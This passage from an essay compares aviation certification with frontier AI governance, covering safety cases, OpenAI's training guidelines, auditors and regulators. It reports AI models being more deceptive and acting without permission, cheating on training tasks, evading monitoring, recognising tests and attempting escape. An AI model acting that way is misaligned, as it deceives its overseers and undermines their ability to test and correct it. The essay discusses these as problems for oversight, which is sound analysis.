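When Pratt & Whitney found contaminated powder, it used its records to identify which discs to recall. The counterpart for AI is a record that links each version of a model to its training data, code, test results and instructions. Investigators also need to know what the model did. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of its agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

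Such records still don't make a model's weights traceable to requirements. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) proposes applying aviation's discipline to the model's written instructions instead, including the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users interact with it. Each document would have to state what counts as success, how to check the results, and when the document stops being valid.

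Zietsman takes the expiry rule from DO-330, the aviation standard for tools that developers use to produce or check software. A developer can reuse an approved tool if nothing has changed. If only the environment the tool runs in has changed, the developer must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must assess the effects and repeat the affected parts of the approval.

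This rule should carry over well. A company that replaces a model or gives an agent a new tool would have to show which of its earlier evidence still applies, but it wouldn't have to start again after every small change.

The paper's measurements are less persuasive. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold, but the criteria come from his own framework, PromptQ, and the figure doesn't show that these documents led to more failures. A model may also fail to follow instructions that are complete and clear. According to a press report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

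### Safety cases

Frontier AI has no accepted development standard like DO-178C. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. Companies and researchers have therefore turned to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

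A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument. For a training run, the claim might be that the model can't reach the internet, and the evidence might be a month of failed escape attempts by an earlier model. In the argument, the developer must explain why a stronger model would also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific doubt like this a "defeater", and they want developers either to answer each one or to accept it openly as a remaining risk.

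OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as aviation's. The Indian Express lists some of the practices it recommends:

- Developers should penalise models that cheat in training tasks.
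- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring.
- Live monitors should detect harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.
- Developers should track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and set thresholds that block further progress.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

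Lee and colleagues explain that the traditional safety case doesn't fit advanced AI because, as used for aircraft, it relies on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known failure modes, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Developers also often have no certified system to compare a new model with, so they may argue that it is no worse than an existing one. That argument can allow risk to increase gradually. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, and reviewers accepted each difference as negligible, the risk would more than double after eight releases.

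A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In that case, running more tests of the same kind raises confidence without revealing how the model will behave in use. OpenAI's threshold for test recognition is a good precaution, but it works only if the developer can detect when the model recognises a test. Tests can also miss problems for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

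The most serious objection is that there is no settled theory of how these models fail. Engineers can extrapolate from a test on a fan blade because they understand a good deal about fatigue, even if Downer is right that such theories are sometimes wrong. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which of a large model's test results will hold in a new situation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the missing step as getting "from something measured to something useful".

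A safety case can't supply that theory, but it can show that the theory is missing, because the author has to state why the evidence supports the claim. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and said that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible, though it hoped that a safety case could put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. For now, safety cases are more useful for deciding whether to stop than for proving that it is safe to continue, because one unanswered doubt can justify a pause.

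### Who checks, and with what powers

The reliability of a developer's own safety argument also depends on who reviews it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Neither acts on behalf of a regulator, as a manufacturer's delegates do in aviation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but this does not commit them to accepting binding decisions from outside.

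*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues for industry bodies. It draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary initiatives can help, because AI companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. Five of its recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

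The history of nuclear power and aviation supports letting an industry help set and enforce its own standards, provided that a government regulator can overrule it. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects and grades their plants, and the grades affect their insurance premiums, but a government regulator can also shut a plant down. ASTM's committees write standards knowing that the FAA may reject them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi. The United States has no AI regulator with the FAA's power to reject such standards and keep a product off the market.

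The table compares the main arrangements with the FAA's.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Consequences of failing |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification | The FAA, or company staff acting on its behalf | No certificate; later, binding repairs, fines or grounding |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission, which may appoint independent experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
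| California's transparency act | The developer publishes its own safety framework, and the state's attorney general enforces the act | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An external auditor | None in law |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | OpenAI's own staff and committees | OpenAI may pause the work or withhold the model |

The EU's powers over AI, which the Commission has been able to use since August 2026, come closest to those of aviation regulators. The EU's maximum fine is also far larger relative to a company's size. The same percentage of Boeing's 2024 revenue would be about $2 billion, while the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million in 2025. But a developer doesn't need a certificate before releasing a general-purpose model in Europe, so the Commission may have to act after people have started using the model.

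American proposals rely more on auditors. SB 315 in Illinois provides for audits from 2028. Developers will probably have replaced their 2026 models several times by then. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let private bodies certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. California's AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, which would at least make them easier to identify.

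President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments gives some idea of whether they will follow it. Researchers scored 16 AI companies on public evidence that they had kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and the average score was 54%.

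It may be best for private auditors to check a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies test the most dangerous capabilities themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports this division of work from the literature. The public bodies would need enough expert staff to run the tests, and even the FAA finds that level of staffing difficult.

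OpenAI itself has asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. By the start of December, OpenAI was proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward proposals for legislation a few hours before OpenAI did.

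OpenAI's preferred measurement, perplexity combined with other evaluations, is not yet suitable for a regulation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Aviation would have the same problem if each engine maker measured temperature on its own private scale.

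### Correcting a model in service

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, which is faster than any airworthiness directive. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. An order to recall such a model would stop further distribution but wouldn't reach every copy already in use.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can act decisively on its own products, but they didn't bind any other company. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, applies to every operator with the same unsafe part. OpenAI says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If two companies train models in similar ways, both models may have the same defect, and a pause by one company doesn't address the defect in the other's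 model.

Regulators need reports from all developers to recognise such patterns. California's act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses aviation's mandatory reporting as a model, but cautions that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness. Reports also have to reach someone who will connect them, and nobody connected the reports about the MD-11 bearings before the UPS crash.

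Replacing models often makes it harder to build a service record, but a popular model accumulates experience quickly. At 100 million tasks a day, it would complete three billion in a month. If none caused a serious failure, and any such failure would have been noticed, the formula used earlier for software tests would give a failure rate below one in a billion tasks, with 95% confidence.

But most of those tasks would be harmless. If one in a million gave the model a real opportunity to do serious damage, the month would include 3,000 relevant cases. The same formula would then show only that the model fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 of them, and the count would start again when the company replaced the model.
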